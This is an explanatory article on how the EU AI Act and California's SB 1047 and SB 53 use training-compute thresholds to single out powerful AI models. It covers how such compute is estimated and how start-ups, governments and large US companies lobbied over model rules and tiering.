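# Industry lobbying over training-compute thresholds in the EU AI Act and California's frontier AI bills

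## Training-compute thresholds and the bills that used them

A training-compute threshold is a legal rule that places duties on an AI model's developer once the model's training has used more than a set amount of computation. Lawmakers in the European Union and California took up the idea in 2023 and 2024 to single out the most powerful models without naming companies or products. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets a threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's SB 1047 would have set one ten times higher, at 10^26, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold.

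Both efforts drew heavy lobbying. In Brussels, the French start-up Mistral, the German firm Aleph Alpha and the governments of France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for the models themselves, and the large US companies made their own requests. In Sacramento, venture investors, Meta, Google and OpenAI argued against SB 1047. Much of the dispute was about what the compute threshold measures and which developers it covers.

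### What training compute measures

These models are very large sets of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a network. To train one, a developer repeatedly runs data through the network, compares the output with what it should have been, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Each arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, is a floating-point operation (FLOP), and training compute is the total number of these operations used in training.

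This total is a number of operations, but it is easily mistaken for a speed because chips are rated in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, illustrates the difference with Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. At full speed, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, so reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 would take roughly 53,000 chips running for a week. A developer could also reach it with 5,300 chips in ten weeks or half as many in twenty.

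Developers of language models rarely need to count operations directly, because a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, which are the words or word fragments that make up the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing a token forward through the network takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about four. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for large "dense" language models, which use every parameter to process every token. Some newer models, called "mixture of experts" models, send each token through only part of the network. For these, *UberWeb* (2026), a paper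 on multilingual training data, counts only the parameters active for each token.

Take Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024 for anyone to download. Meta's Llama Team, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), put it at 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same total, which is nearly four times the EU threshold and a little over a third of California's.

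Now take a hypothetical small model, with 7 billion parameters and 8 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP

The hypothetical model's total is about a thirtieth of the EU threshold and a three-hundredth of California's. The number of parameters alone does not determine training compute, because a developer can train a small model on much more text. Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, which *UberWeb* converts to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is five times the hypothetical model's total, at nearly the same size, but only about a sixth of the EU's 10^25 threshold.

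A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran in seconds, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieved in practice. The European Commission gives the example of an image generator whose training took 200,000 chip-hours on A100s. At an assumed peak of 300 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation, the training used about 10^23 FLOP. Providers may use either method if they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%. With that margin, a model estimated at 8 × 10^24 FLOP could have passed the 10^25 threshold.

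Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on which computation is counted. The EU total is cumulative, so it includes the main training run (pre-training), fine-tuning, and the generation of non-public synthetic training data. Providers may leave out safety testing, failed experiments, and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs they used to teach a smaller one. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually added around 1% to the total in 2024 and they thought it impractical to measure again each time someone adjusted a model.

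### Why legislators chose it

Lawmakers wanted to regulate capability, which is hard to write into a statute. The AI Act's upper class consists of models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. In the European Commission's text, *Recital 111* (a recital is an introductory paragraph giving the reasons for a law) describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". Lawmakers used this imperfect measure for largely practical reasons.

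Anyone with the basic facts about a model can work out its training compute. The European Commission points out that this measure combines the size of the model and the amount of data, so the law needs one threshold instead of two. The Commission considered the alternative, listing everything that a general-purpose model should be able to do, not feasible.

Developers also know roughly how much compute a model will use before training starts, because they have already settled on parameters, data, chips and budget, whereas capability tests have to wait until there is a model to test. The legislators relied on this in *Recital 112*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, where they reasoned that training takes planning, including "the upfront allocation of compute resources", so a provider can know before the run ends that it will cross the threshold. Heim and Koessler add that early notice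 lets a developer take precautions during training, such as guarding the parameters against theft. They also note that outsiders can check the figure. A cloud company that rents out the chips can see how much computing a customer has bought without seeing the model or its data.

Compute costs money, so a training-compute threshold is also a rough test of a developer's means. Heim and Koessler put the price of a 10^25 run at about $7 million and that of a 10^26 run at about $70 million. These estimates are low because they assume a rental price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip, which Heim and Koessler describe as optimistic, and leave out staff and all the computing before and after the main run. As computing gets cheaper, more developers can afford to cross the threshold. Heim and Koessler regard compute as a "very crude proxy for risk" and would use it to decide which models deserve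 a closer look, leaving the choice of safeguards mostly to later tests.

### The US executive order of October 2023

The precedent for the 10^26 threshold was Executive Order 14110 on AI, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It set reporting requirements for any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to tell the government about such models while still planning or training them, describe how they protected the models' parameters, and hand over the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour.

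The order required companies to report but, as Heim and Koessler observe, did not require them to carry out the tests, although a company with nothing to report would have looked irresponsible. The threshold could change, since the Secretary of Commerce was to define the technical conditions and update them regularly. It was meant for future models, and in July 2024 Heim and Koessler knew of no model that a developer had officially reported above 10^26. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. By then SB 1047 had adopted the number, and its author had said that the bill drew heavily on the order.

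### The European Union: a presumption above 10^25

Three institutions make EU law. The European Commission, the Union's executive, drafts the proposal. The European Parliament, which citizens elect directly, and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, each amend it and must then agree on one text. They usually do so in trilogues, which are closed negotiations between the three institutions. For a law of this kind, the Council needs the votes of at least 15 governments representing 65% of the Union's population, so a few large states can seriously obstruct it. The governments take turns chairing the Council for six months each. Spain held this presidency in the second half of 2023 and so represented the other governments in the decisive trilogues on the AI Act.

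The Act they agreed on has two tiers for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. As a guide, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds a second, lower figure of 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The hypothetical 7-billion-parameter model would qualify if it could perform a wide range of tasks competently. Its provider would then have to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, subject to some exemptions for open-source models.

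Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a model whose cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which places it in the upper tier of models "with systemic risk". According to Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, an analysis from the law firm Pinsent Masons, the provider must also evaluate such a model, including by adversarial testing. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and the hardware it runs on secure.

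The European Commission's text of *Article 52* sets out how a provider can rebut the presumption. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notification, it may submit arguments that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the systemic-risk tier.

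The Commission may also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as the number of its users or the quality of its training data. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission can also change the threshold by a delegated act, a secondary rule that it adopts without reopening the law.

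### California: coverage above 10^26 and $100 million

California's legislature has two houses, the Senate and the Assembly. A bill must pass both in the same wording before it reaches the governor, who can sign or veto it. The houses can override a veto only with a two-thirds majority in each. "SB" stands for Senate bill. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53.

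SB 1047 would have applied to "covered models", defined as those trained using more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. (The bill had a separate rule for expensive fine-tuning of a model that was already covered.) A model that met both conditions would have been covered by definition, with no presumption to rebut, and its developer would have had safety duties starting before training. The bill would have applied to developers doing business in California, wherever they were located.

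The second condition could have mattered because Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^26 run costs about $70 million, so a developer might have passed the compute test and still fallen short on cost. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would have failed the compute test however much Meta had spent on it. But the tenfold gap between the two jurisdictions' thresholds was narrower than it seems, because the same paper reports that the compute used to train notable models grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest training runs grow tenfold in about twenty months.

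SB 53 kept the 10^26 figure and dropped the training-cost test. Its heaviest duties apply to a "large frontier developer", one that exceeds both the compute threshold and an annual revenue threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) lists bills from two other states, New York and Michigan, among those that make duties depend on compute or development cost.

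### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act. |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council adopts its negotiating position. |
| 14 June 2023 | The Parliament adopts its negotiating position. |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with a reporting threshold of 10^26. |
| November 2023 | France, Germany and Italy circulate a non-paper (an unofficial position paper) on foundation models. |
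| 8–9 December 2023 | Parliament and Council negotiators reach a provisional deal on the AI Act. |
| 7 February 2024 | Senator Wiener introduces SB 1047. |
| 13 March 2024 | The Parliament approves the AI Act. |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council gives the AI Act its final approval. |
| 21 May 2024 | The California Senate passes SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1. |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force. |
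| 15 August 2024 | Wiener amends SB 1047 after comments from industry. |
| 28 August 2024 | The California Assembly passes SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16. |
| 29 August 2024 | The California Senate passes the amended bill by 30 votes to 9. |
| 29 September 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047. |
| 7 January 2025 | Wiener introduces SB 53. |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110. |
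| 18 July 2025 | The Commission publishes its guidelines on general-purpose AI models. |
| 2 August 2025 | The AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models begin to apply. |
| 29 September 2025 | Governor Newsom signs SB 53. |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect. |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus amendments to the AI Act enter into force; the 10^25 threshold stays in Article 51. |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose AI models begins. |

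## The case against regulating models: Mistral, Aleph Alpha, France, Germany and Italy

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for AI models themselves. It classified AI systems by their intended use, and a company's duties depended on that use. In June 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Parliament added duties for developers of "foundation models", which the final Act calls general-purpose AI models.

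The new duties in draft Article 28b applied to foundation models of every size. Developers would have had to show that they had identified and reduced foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, before and during development. They would also have had to document the remaining risks, write technical documentation and instructions, summarise the copyrighted material in their training data, and ensure adequate performance, predictability and cybersecurity.

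Mistral and Aleph Alpha, two young companies that trained their own language models, led the European opposition. Former Meta and DeepMind researchers had founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023, while Aleph Alpha dated from 2019. Both companies argued that a model does no harm until someone uses it, so the law should regulate uses, as the Commission had proposed. They also argued that young European companies, unlike large American ones, could not afford to comply with duties on the model itself, and that Europe would end up buying its AI from the United States.

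### Risk arises in use

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's co-founder and chief executive, compared a model to a programming language in a statement that the software developer Willison (2023) reproduced on his blog. He argued that people can write malware in C, yet governments ban malware and strengthen networks instead of regulating C. "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage," Mensch wrote, and he saw nothing in the behaviour of language models that justified a different approach.

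Mistral had already acted on this view. It released its first model, Mistral 7B, in autumn 2023 without any moderation mechanism, and users found that it gave detailed bomb-making instructions, which ChatGPT and Google's Bard refused to give. In Sifted's *It is up to developers—not builders—to make AI safe* (2023), Mensch said that this "was not a mistake". He thought the best way to ensure safety was to build a model that can answer anything and then instruct it on what it may answer. He thought whoever makes an application should be responsible for distributing it safely, but accepted that companies like Mistral should supply the tools for restricting a model.

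This division of labour suits a bank that builds a customer-service chatbot, because the bank has good reason to add the restrictions. It does little about someone who downloads the model for the bomb-making instructions, since that person has no reason to add them and a law on uses applies only once the misuse has begun.

Jascha Bareis argued in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that security gaps, poor performance and discriminatory biases in one model can spread to every application built on it. A second Verfassungsblog article (2023) made this point about weak cybersecurity, which may give attackers a way into many applications. A company that builds on a model can test for such defects and filter some of the output, but it usually lacks the training data and documentation needed to trace a defect to its source.

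Some of the governments' supporters shared this worry. The German AI Association (2023) represents more than 400 companies, including model developers and businesses that build on their models. It backed France, Germany and Italy and wanted the Act to concentrate on high-risk applications. But it warned that companies without enough documentation of a model's capabilities would face a liability risk they could not manage. Many of these companies are small, and they might turn to developers rich enough to promise to cover their customers' legal liability, which would make the largest developers even stronger.

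### Model rules and the Act's design

Under what its drafters call a risk-based approach, the Act bans some uses of AI, places heavy duties on a list of high-risk ones and leaves most others alone. A foundation model does not fit into these classes, because one customer may use it to write poems and another to screen job applicants. Opponents of model rules concluded that duties on the model would burden harmless and dangerous uses alike. The German AI Association wanted legislators to keep the law close to its original scope of regulating product safety and the market.

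*A law for foundation models*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that the Act should have a category for these models. EU product-safety law assumes that a product has an intended purpose, but a foundation model has countless possible purposes, many of which its developer did not foresee. Under the Commission's original design, it would therefore fall outside the Act altogether. Opponents of regulating models agreed that they did not fit the Commission's categories, but thought legislators should leave them out.

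Opponents also claimed that no other product faces rules at the level of the model. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, called this unconvincing in *Protect the EU AI Act* and pointed out that companies such as OpenAI charge for access to their models. A model sold this way is a product, unlike a component that customers never see. Mensch's comparison with the programming language C is weaker for the same reason.

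### The cost of compliance for young companies

Jonas Andrulis, Aleph Alpha's founder and chief executive, made the cost argument in his written evidence, *Schriftliche Stellungnahme von Jonas Andrulis*, for a hearing of the German parliament's digital committee in May 2023. He asked how a small company was supposed to comply with Article 28b, since it would have to employ or buy in expertise on constitutional law, environmental protection, health and safety. Much of that work is the same whatever the size of the developer, so it takes a larger share of a small company's budget.

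Aleph Alpha had raised €28 million by then, which Andrulis put at three orders of magnitude less than OpenAI. He was not surprised that rich companies from outside Europe were calling for strong regulation, since they had large legal teams to meet the requirements and, if necessary, fight over them in court. He said the proposed rules were already a burden because customers were anticipating them in contract negotiations, although the drafts kept changing and left many legal terms undefined.

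Andrulis gave no estimate of the cost of Article 28b and wrote that nobody could foresee it. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2023) cited Commission data to say that a company with 50 employees could pay well over €300,000 to put a single AI-enabled product on the market. But that figure is the cost of the rules for AI products, which the opponents of model rules wanted to keep, so if anything it supports their critics. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, objected in *Europe’s imperative to shape a safe AI future* that an Act limited to applications would mainly burden smaller businesses, while the handful of large companies that develop foundation models regulated themselves.

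The two start-ups were also raising more money. Mistral had raised €105 million four weeks after its launch, and it announced another $415 million in December 2023. Aleph Alpha had raised more than $500 million by January 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Aleph Alpha CEO Warns Big Tech May Use Dominance to Control AI* (2024). Both still had far less money than OpenAI. Andrulis continued to criticise the Act, saying it risked diverting founders' energy from innovation to compliance. That is a real burden, and new funding does not remove it, but it is a weaker objection than the claim that companies could not afford to comply.

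### Dependence on American models

On 30 June 2023 more than 150 executives published a letter against the Parliament's text. *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a ‘critical productivity gap’* (Shin, 2023) lists the heads of Renault and Siemens among them. Mistral's three founders signed, as did Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who held shares in Mistral and led its lobbying on the Act. The signatories also included Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at the American company Meta.

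In their *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission*, also addressed to the Council and the Parliament, the executives predicted that heavy obligations would drive innovative companies abroad and cause investors to withdraw. They wrote that countries with the most powerful language models would have "a decisive competitive advantage", and that these models would shape Europe's culture as well as its economy because they would replace search engines and become people's everyday assistants. The executives gave no figures to support these predictions.

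They wanted the law to set broad principles for foundation models and an expert EU body to fill in the details and revise them as the technology changed. They also listed three requirements "that must be enforced": a duty of care in developing models, standard labels on AI-generated content, and safety testing of new models before release.

Cédric O's best-known remark was also conditional. In October 2023, according to VentureBeat's *The EU AI Act passed but Mistral parties on*, he said the Act "could kill Mistral" or allow it to grow, depending on its final form, with a large grey zone in between. But as a minister in 2022, he had said that "we need more regulation" and that he would accept different frameworks in Europe and the United States as a result, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a campaign group that monitors business lobbying in Brussels.

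The Irish Times' *Will regulation help or hinder AI innovation in Europe?* (2023) suggested that Mistral could gain from regulation, because its American competitors had already trained their systems with apparently little regard for the legal protection of content. Mensch expected many European customers to be unwilling to rely on American providers and planned to take advantage of this. Mistral's partnership with Microsoft in February 2024 gave critics another reason to question the appeal to European independence.

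### The statement of 24 October 2023

By October, Spain, which held the Council presidency, was looking for a compromise with the Parliament. It proposed transparency duties for all foundation models and further duties for "very capable" ones, which it would identify by training compute. It also proposed separate duties for widely used general-purpose systems, which it would identify by number of users. The European AI Forum, which represents AI companies, replied on the day of the fourth trilogue, together with Aleph Alpha and the start-ups Lengoo and Nyonic.

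In European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models/General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), the four organisations wrote that they were "not opposed to a multi-tiered approach", but they objected to using training compute as the criterion for the second tier. They argued that it had no bearing on the risk a model posed and indicated nothing about the model's capabilities except that the model might be large. They added that legislators would constantly have to update any fixed metric and that developers could easily get around it.

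The signatories made two technical mistakes. They described the proposed measure as operations per second, when it was a total number of operations, and they associated it with ordinary processors (CPUs) instead of the graphics chips (GPUs) used to train large models. Neither mistake affects their points about updating and avoidance.

They proposed distinguishing between open and closed models instead, with duties for both. Every developer would document the model, its training data, its known risks and its environmental impact, red-team it internally, and cooperate with the authority. Developers who published the model, the risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have no further duties. The rest would also need red-teaming by outside testers, whom the EU's new AI Office would vet, and a system for assessing and reducing risks. They would have to share information with companies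 building on their models and undergo regular checks by independent auditors after release.

In October, Aleph Alpha signed a proposal for binding duties on every foundation model and independent audits of closed ones. This is hard to reconcile with its other lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory cites papers, obtained by the German group LobbyControl, in which the company insisted that the law should regulate only the application of AI models and not the models themselves.

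### How the argument became government policy

The French government was sympathetic before the executives published their letter. In early June 2023, the digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that he did not want to constrain European companies competing with the American giants, The Irish Times reported. Both start-ups then had ready access to ministers; Aleph Alpha alone had twelve meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November. Corporate Europe Observatory credits this lobbying with turning the two governments against model rules. The timing and the similar wording suggest that the lobbying likely had some influence, but Barrot's remarks suggest that the companies were partly lobbying people who already agreed with them.

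On 30 October the economy ministers of the three countries, Robert Habeck of Germany, Bruno Le Maire of France and Adolfo Urso of Italy, met industry representatives in Rome. Their communiqué, published by the Italian Embassy in Paris as *Italia, Germania e Francia rafforzano la cooperazione sull’intelligenza artificiale*, is mostly about investment, start-ups and red tape, and does not call for exempting foundation models. Habeck came closest to the companies' argument when he said the Act should set rules "where specific risks arise in application", but he also asked for "innovation-friendly regulation" of general-purpose AI.

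In the Council's Telecom Working Party, where officials from the member states go through draft digital laws, the three governments went further and rejected any rules for foundation models. Spain could hardly offer the Parliament a tiered system that the three largest member states opposed. On 10 November, a technical meeting of staff from the EU institutions to prepare the next trilogue broke down over the issue. According to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023), the whole Act was now at risk.

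On 15 November, Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, mentioned that legislators could resolve the dispute by leaving foundation models out of the text and letting a future AI body and later implementing acts deal with them, though he did not want this outcome. Two days later, Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that the main German and French industry associations, BDI and MEDEF, had written to the negotiators to oppose the two-tier approach.

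### The joint non-paper

The three governments circulated their joint non-paper on Saturday 18 November. Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) repeated a phrase from the Rome communiqué about "reducing unnecessary administrative burdens on Companies". It started from Mensch's premise that the risks lie in applying AI systems and not in the technology. The governments therefore wanted the Act to regulate general-purpose AI systems, the finished products that people can put to specific uses, and not the models inside them.

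France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for the models, based on principles that the G7 had been developing in its Hiroshima process. Each developer would have to publish a model card, a document describing how the model works, what it can do and where its limits are. The three governments said developers already included, for example, the number of parameters, the intended use, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming to assess security in such cards.

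An AI governance body could help write guidelines and check how developers applied the model cards. Companies would have an easy way to report a developer who broke the code, and the authority would make suspected violations public. There would be no sanctions at first.

The governments opposed a two-tier approach in a single sentence that gave no reason. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, drawing on a Reuters report, explains that an earlier idea had been to bind only the major providers, most of them American. The three governments feared that customers would then trust the smaller European providers less and leave them. This fear is in tension with the argument about costs, because if customers value a supplier's legal duties that highly, a small company gets some benefit from what it spends on them.

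The Parliament's reaction was hostile. "This is a declaration of war," one of its officials told Euractiv. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, defended the proposal, saying Europe had to regulate applications and not the technology if it wanted to compete at the highest level.

### What authorities could have enforced

The model card would have been developers' only clear obligation. The non-paper does not require developers to reduce risks that testing reveals, and it sets no minimum safety standard for models. The card had to address "some level of transparency and security", which leaves the required level open. A developer might therefore have complied fully by publishing an accurate card for an insecure model.

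A developer who published no model card would at first have faced only publicity. Penalties could come only after an observation period, whose length the governments did not specify. If others observed and reported repeated breaches of the transparency requirements during that period, and the developers failed to correct them, an analysis of these failures and an impact assessment would follow, and "a sanction system could then be set up". The governments did not explain who would set it up or whether this would take a new law.

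It is also unclear whom the rules would have bound. The Decoder describes them as voluntary but binding on any company that signs up to them. But the governments wrote that developers of foundation models "would have to define model cards", which sounds like a duty on all developers. Bareis asked in Verfassungsblog how a rule could be mandatory without enforcement or sanctions. He was wrong that there would be no external check, because the governance body could have inspected the cards. He was right that there would be no penalties during the observation period, and there might never have been any.

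### Objections to model rules and objections to a compute threshold

A tier for the most capable models would have answered much of the cost argument, because few European companies were close to building such models. Mistral 7B had about 7 billion parameters. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, so a model of that size would need about 240 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold negotiators later chose. Alibaba trained the slightly larger Qwen3-8B on 36 trillion. In March 2024, shortly before the Parliament approved the Act, Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that only GPT-4 met the threshold.

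The start-ups, however, intended to grow. Andrulis had told the German parliament that Europe needed its own alternative to GPT-4, and a company that succeeded in building one might well have crossed the threshold into the upper tier and taken on its extra obligations.

None of the companies, associations or governments proposed a higher number in these documents. Some opposed binding duties on models, some opposed dividing models into tiers, and others accepted duties or even tiers but not training compute as the test:

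| Who | Duties on model developers | Stricter tier for some models | Training compute as the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mensch, for Mistral | Supply safety tools; no regulation of the model | Opposed | Opposed along with the tiers |
| Signatories of the *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission* | Duty of care, labelling and safety testing, under broad legal principles | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
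| European AI Forum with Aleph Alpha, Lengoo and Nyonic | Documentation, internal red-teaming and cooperation with the authority | Accepted, for closed models | Rejected |
| Italy, France and Germany | Model cards under codes of conduct, without initial sanctions | Opposed | Not mentioned |
| German AI Association | A defined list of minimum requirements for a defined set of developers | Critical, for lack of clear criteria | Rejected |

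A higher threshold would have satisfied few of them. Mensch objected to regulating models at all, and the European AI Forum thought compute was the wrong measure at any level. Raising the threshold would mainly have helped a company that accepted the upper tier but wanted to stay out of it for longer.

The final Act contained binding duties for models, a second tier and a compute threshold, and both start-ups soon said they could live with it. Mensch called it "perfectly manageable", according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Andrulis described it as "not horrible" and earlier drafts as "much worse" in MLex's *EU’s AI Act is 'not horrible,' Aleph Alpha CEO says*, though he warned about the cost of compliance. Both companies had reason to sound content, since they could no longer stop the law. But in March 2025 Mensch still considered regulation to be "in a workable state" and not Europe's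 biggest problem, although he thought the Act had been premature and too focused on technology (Bertuzzi, 2025).

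## What Google, Microsoft, Meta and trade associations asked for in Brussels

The large American companies lobbied on the same drafts as Mistral and Aleph Alpha, but they did not all want the same thing. Google and Microsoft sent position papers to the member states' governments during the trilogues, and Meta sent a long table of amendments. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained these documents through freedom-of-information requests to the Swedish government and drew on them in *Byte by byte*.

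Google, Microsoft and Meta all opposed requiring developers to summarise the copyrighted material in their training data, and wanted to narrow or drop the environmental duties the Parliament had proposed. They disagreed about whether models should be subject to binding rules at all, and about which models those rules should cover.

### Amendments to the Parliament's text

In September 2023 the companies were responding to two drafts of the AI Act. The Council's draft would have applied some of the requirements for high-risk AI to all general-purpose systems and left the Commission to work out the details. Article 28b of the Parliament's draft would have put a separate set of duties on the providers of every foundation model.

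Microsoft told the Commission in March that the law should address the risk of applications and not the technology, according to minutes that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained. By 11 September, it had changed its position. In its recommendations for the trilogues, Microsoft (2023) asked negotiators to delete the Council's version, which it thought would burden many low-risk systems, and to keep the Parliament's rules for foundation models, though it proposed a line-by-line rewrite of Article 28b.

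The Parliament wanted developers to show they had reduced "reasonably foreseeable" risks. Microsoft asked to change this to "identified" risks, because it thought only the company deploying a model could foresee the risks of a particular use. But under that wording, a developer that had not looked hard for a risk could say it had never identified it. Microsoft also asked for "appropriate" instead of "extensive" documentation, and for record-keeping procedures instead of a full quality management system.

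Microsoft struck out both references to independent experts in the Parliament's text. It objected that a blanket requirement to involve them would be disproportionate, that there were too few qualified auditors, and that nobody knew who would count as independent. The Parliament's wording was milder than a blanket requirement, since it mentioned involving experts as an example of an appropriate method. Microsoft added that it had already committed to arranging access for independent auditors to its own highly capable future models. It was therefore willing to accept outside review of some models voluntarily, but not as a legal duty.

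Microsoft's amendments would have placed fewer duties on developers who did not put their models on the market. These developers would still have had to reduce identified risks and check their training data, but they would not have had to meet the safety and cybersecurity requirements or register the model in an EU database. Microsoft presented this as protection for open-source development.

Meta (2023) went into much more detail in a 134-page document. It copied the negotiators' layout, with the Commission's, Parliament's and Council's texts side by side. In the fourth column, which the negotiators used for the draft agreement, Meta put "Meta's suggestion" and its reasons for each change.

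Meta preferred no separate regime for foundation models. If the negotiators insisted on one, it wanted them to exempt open models. Failing that, it wanted Article 28b to apply only to closed models and a new Article 28c to cover open ones. Meta already let others download its Llama models, so both fallbacks would have helped it more than OpenAI or Google, which kept their most capable models closed.

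### Duties for the most capable models only

The negotiators were running short of time. A Council of the EU note records that the trilogue of 2 and 3 October ended without agreement on how to classify high-risk systems, which uses to list as high-risk, or what the Act should cover. Spain then proposed its tiers, which singled out "very capable" foundation models and general-purpose systems used "at scale", meaning by many users.

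Microsoft sent governments an updated position on 13 October, four days before the press reported this plan. It wanted the Act to focus "only on the most capable category of models on the market and anticipated". Corporate Europe Observatory, which quotes the line, sees the timing as evidence that Microsoft had inside knowledge and the proposal as an attempt to exempt all weaker models from the Act's duties.

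Microsoft's new position would have removed duties mainly from smaller developers, not from Microsoft itself. The Future Society, a think tank, estimated that about ten providers would fall into the "very capable" class, including Microsoft, its partner OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon. In the quoted line, Microsoft did not specify how regulators should identify the most capable models.

Microsoft went further outside Brussels than in it. On 26 October it submitted a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit that supported a coordinated global licensing regime for frontier models (the most advanced ones), according to a summary in AGORA's archive entry *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)*. The paper also described a joint board through which Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed such models before release.

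### Google's objections to measures of size

In early September, Google wanted the Act to cover only the most capable foundation models, and only when deployed for high-risk uses. In mid-October it responded to Spain's plan with a non-paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, which addressed the proposed measures one by one.

On training compute, Google accepted that larger models had so far tended to be more capable, but argued that this held only if the architecture, training algorithm and data stayed the same. Developers kept changing all three. Small models such as Mistral 7B already performed surprisingly well, and a developer could also "distil" a large model by training a smaller one on its behaviour. Google's example of a more efficient algorithm, LoRA, was a poor one, because LoRA reduces the computation needed to adapt a trained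 model but not the computation in the original training run.

Google also argued that a compute threshold treats two models trained with the same number of FLOP alike, even if one is safer. In its example, one developer checks the data for errors and bias, tests the model continuously and keeps evaluating it after release, while the other does none of this. A threshold could also miss a small but dangerous model.

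Google had different objections to using the number of users as a measure of risk. Nobody knows the number until after release, and it changes all the time. Google argued that ten officials who rely on a model in a critical sector may do more damage than millions of people who use it for trivial tasks, and that someone with bad intentions will seek out a suitable model however unpopular it is. It also found it unclear how to count the users of a model that other companies had built into many products. Google rejected the amount of training data as a measure too, because models trained on little data can be risky and developers can fine-tune models trained on a lot of data for riskier uses.

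Google asked the negotiators to reject the tier for systems "at scale", which it thought overlapped with the rules for very capable models. In its non-paper, Google preferred to limit binding rules to high-risk applications and have the Commission draw up a code of practice for the most advanced models, but it also described a top tier that it could accept if legislators required one. This position is less absolute than the one Corporate Europe Observatory reported, which was that Google wanted the negotiators to reject the tier for advanced models.

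### Performance tests and voluntary codes

That tier would depend on a model's performance. Google compared performance tests to crash tests for cars, which examine the finished car rather than how the factory made it. Regulators would look for models with "materially new capabilities that could present new safety risks", however much compute was used to train them. The tests would also account for any safeguards the developer had added.

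Google admitted in its non-paper that performance evaluations and benchmarks "are not commonly established or defined". It therefore wanted the Act to state only an objective, addressing new risks from new capabilities, and to leave the tests, passing marks and safeguards to voluntary codes or similar forums. Its argument for keeping them out of the statute was reasonable, since any specific tests legislators had already written into the law would have been out of date by October 2023.

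But Parliament and Council negotiators reached their deal late on 8 December, less than two months after Google wrote, which was too soon to have developed and agreed on a set of benchmarks. If they had followed Google's advice, the Act would have had a top tier with no way to tell which models belonged in it until a code that the companies helped to write supplied the answer. Developers could, by contrast, calculate their training compute straight away. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the December deal, still counted uncertain benchmarking methods among the questions it raised.

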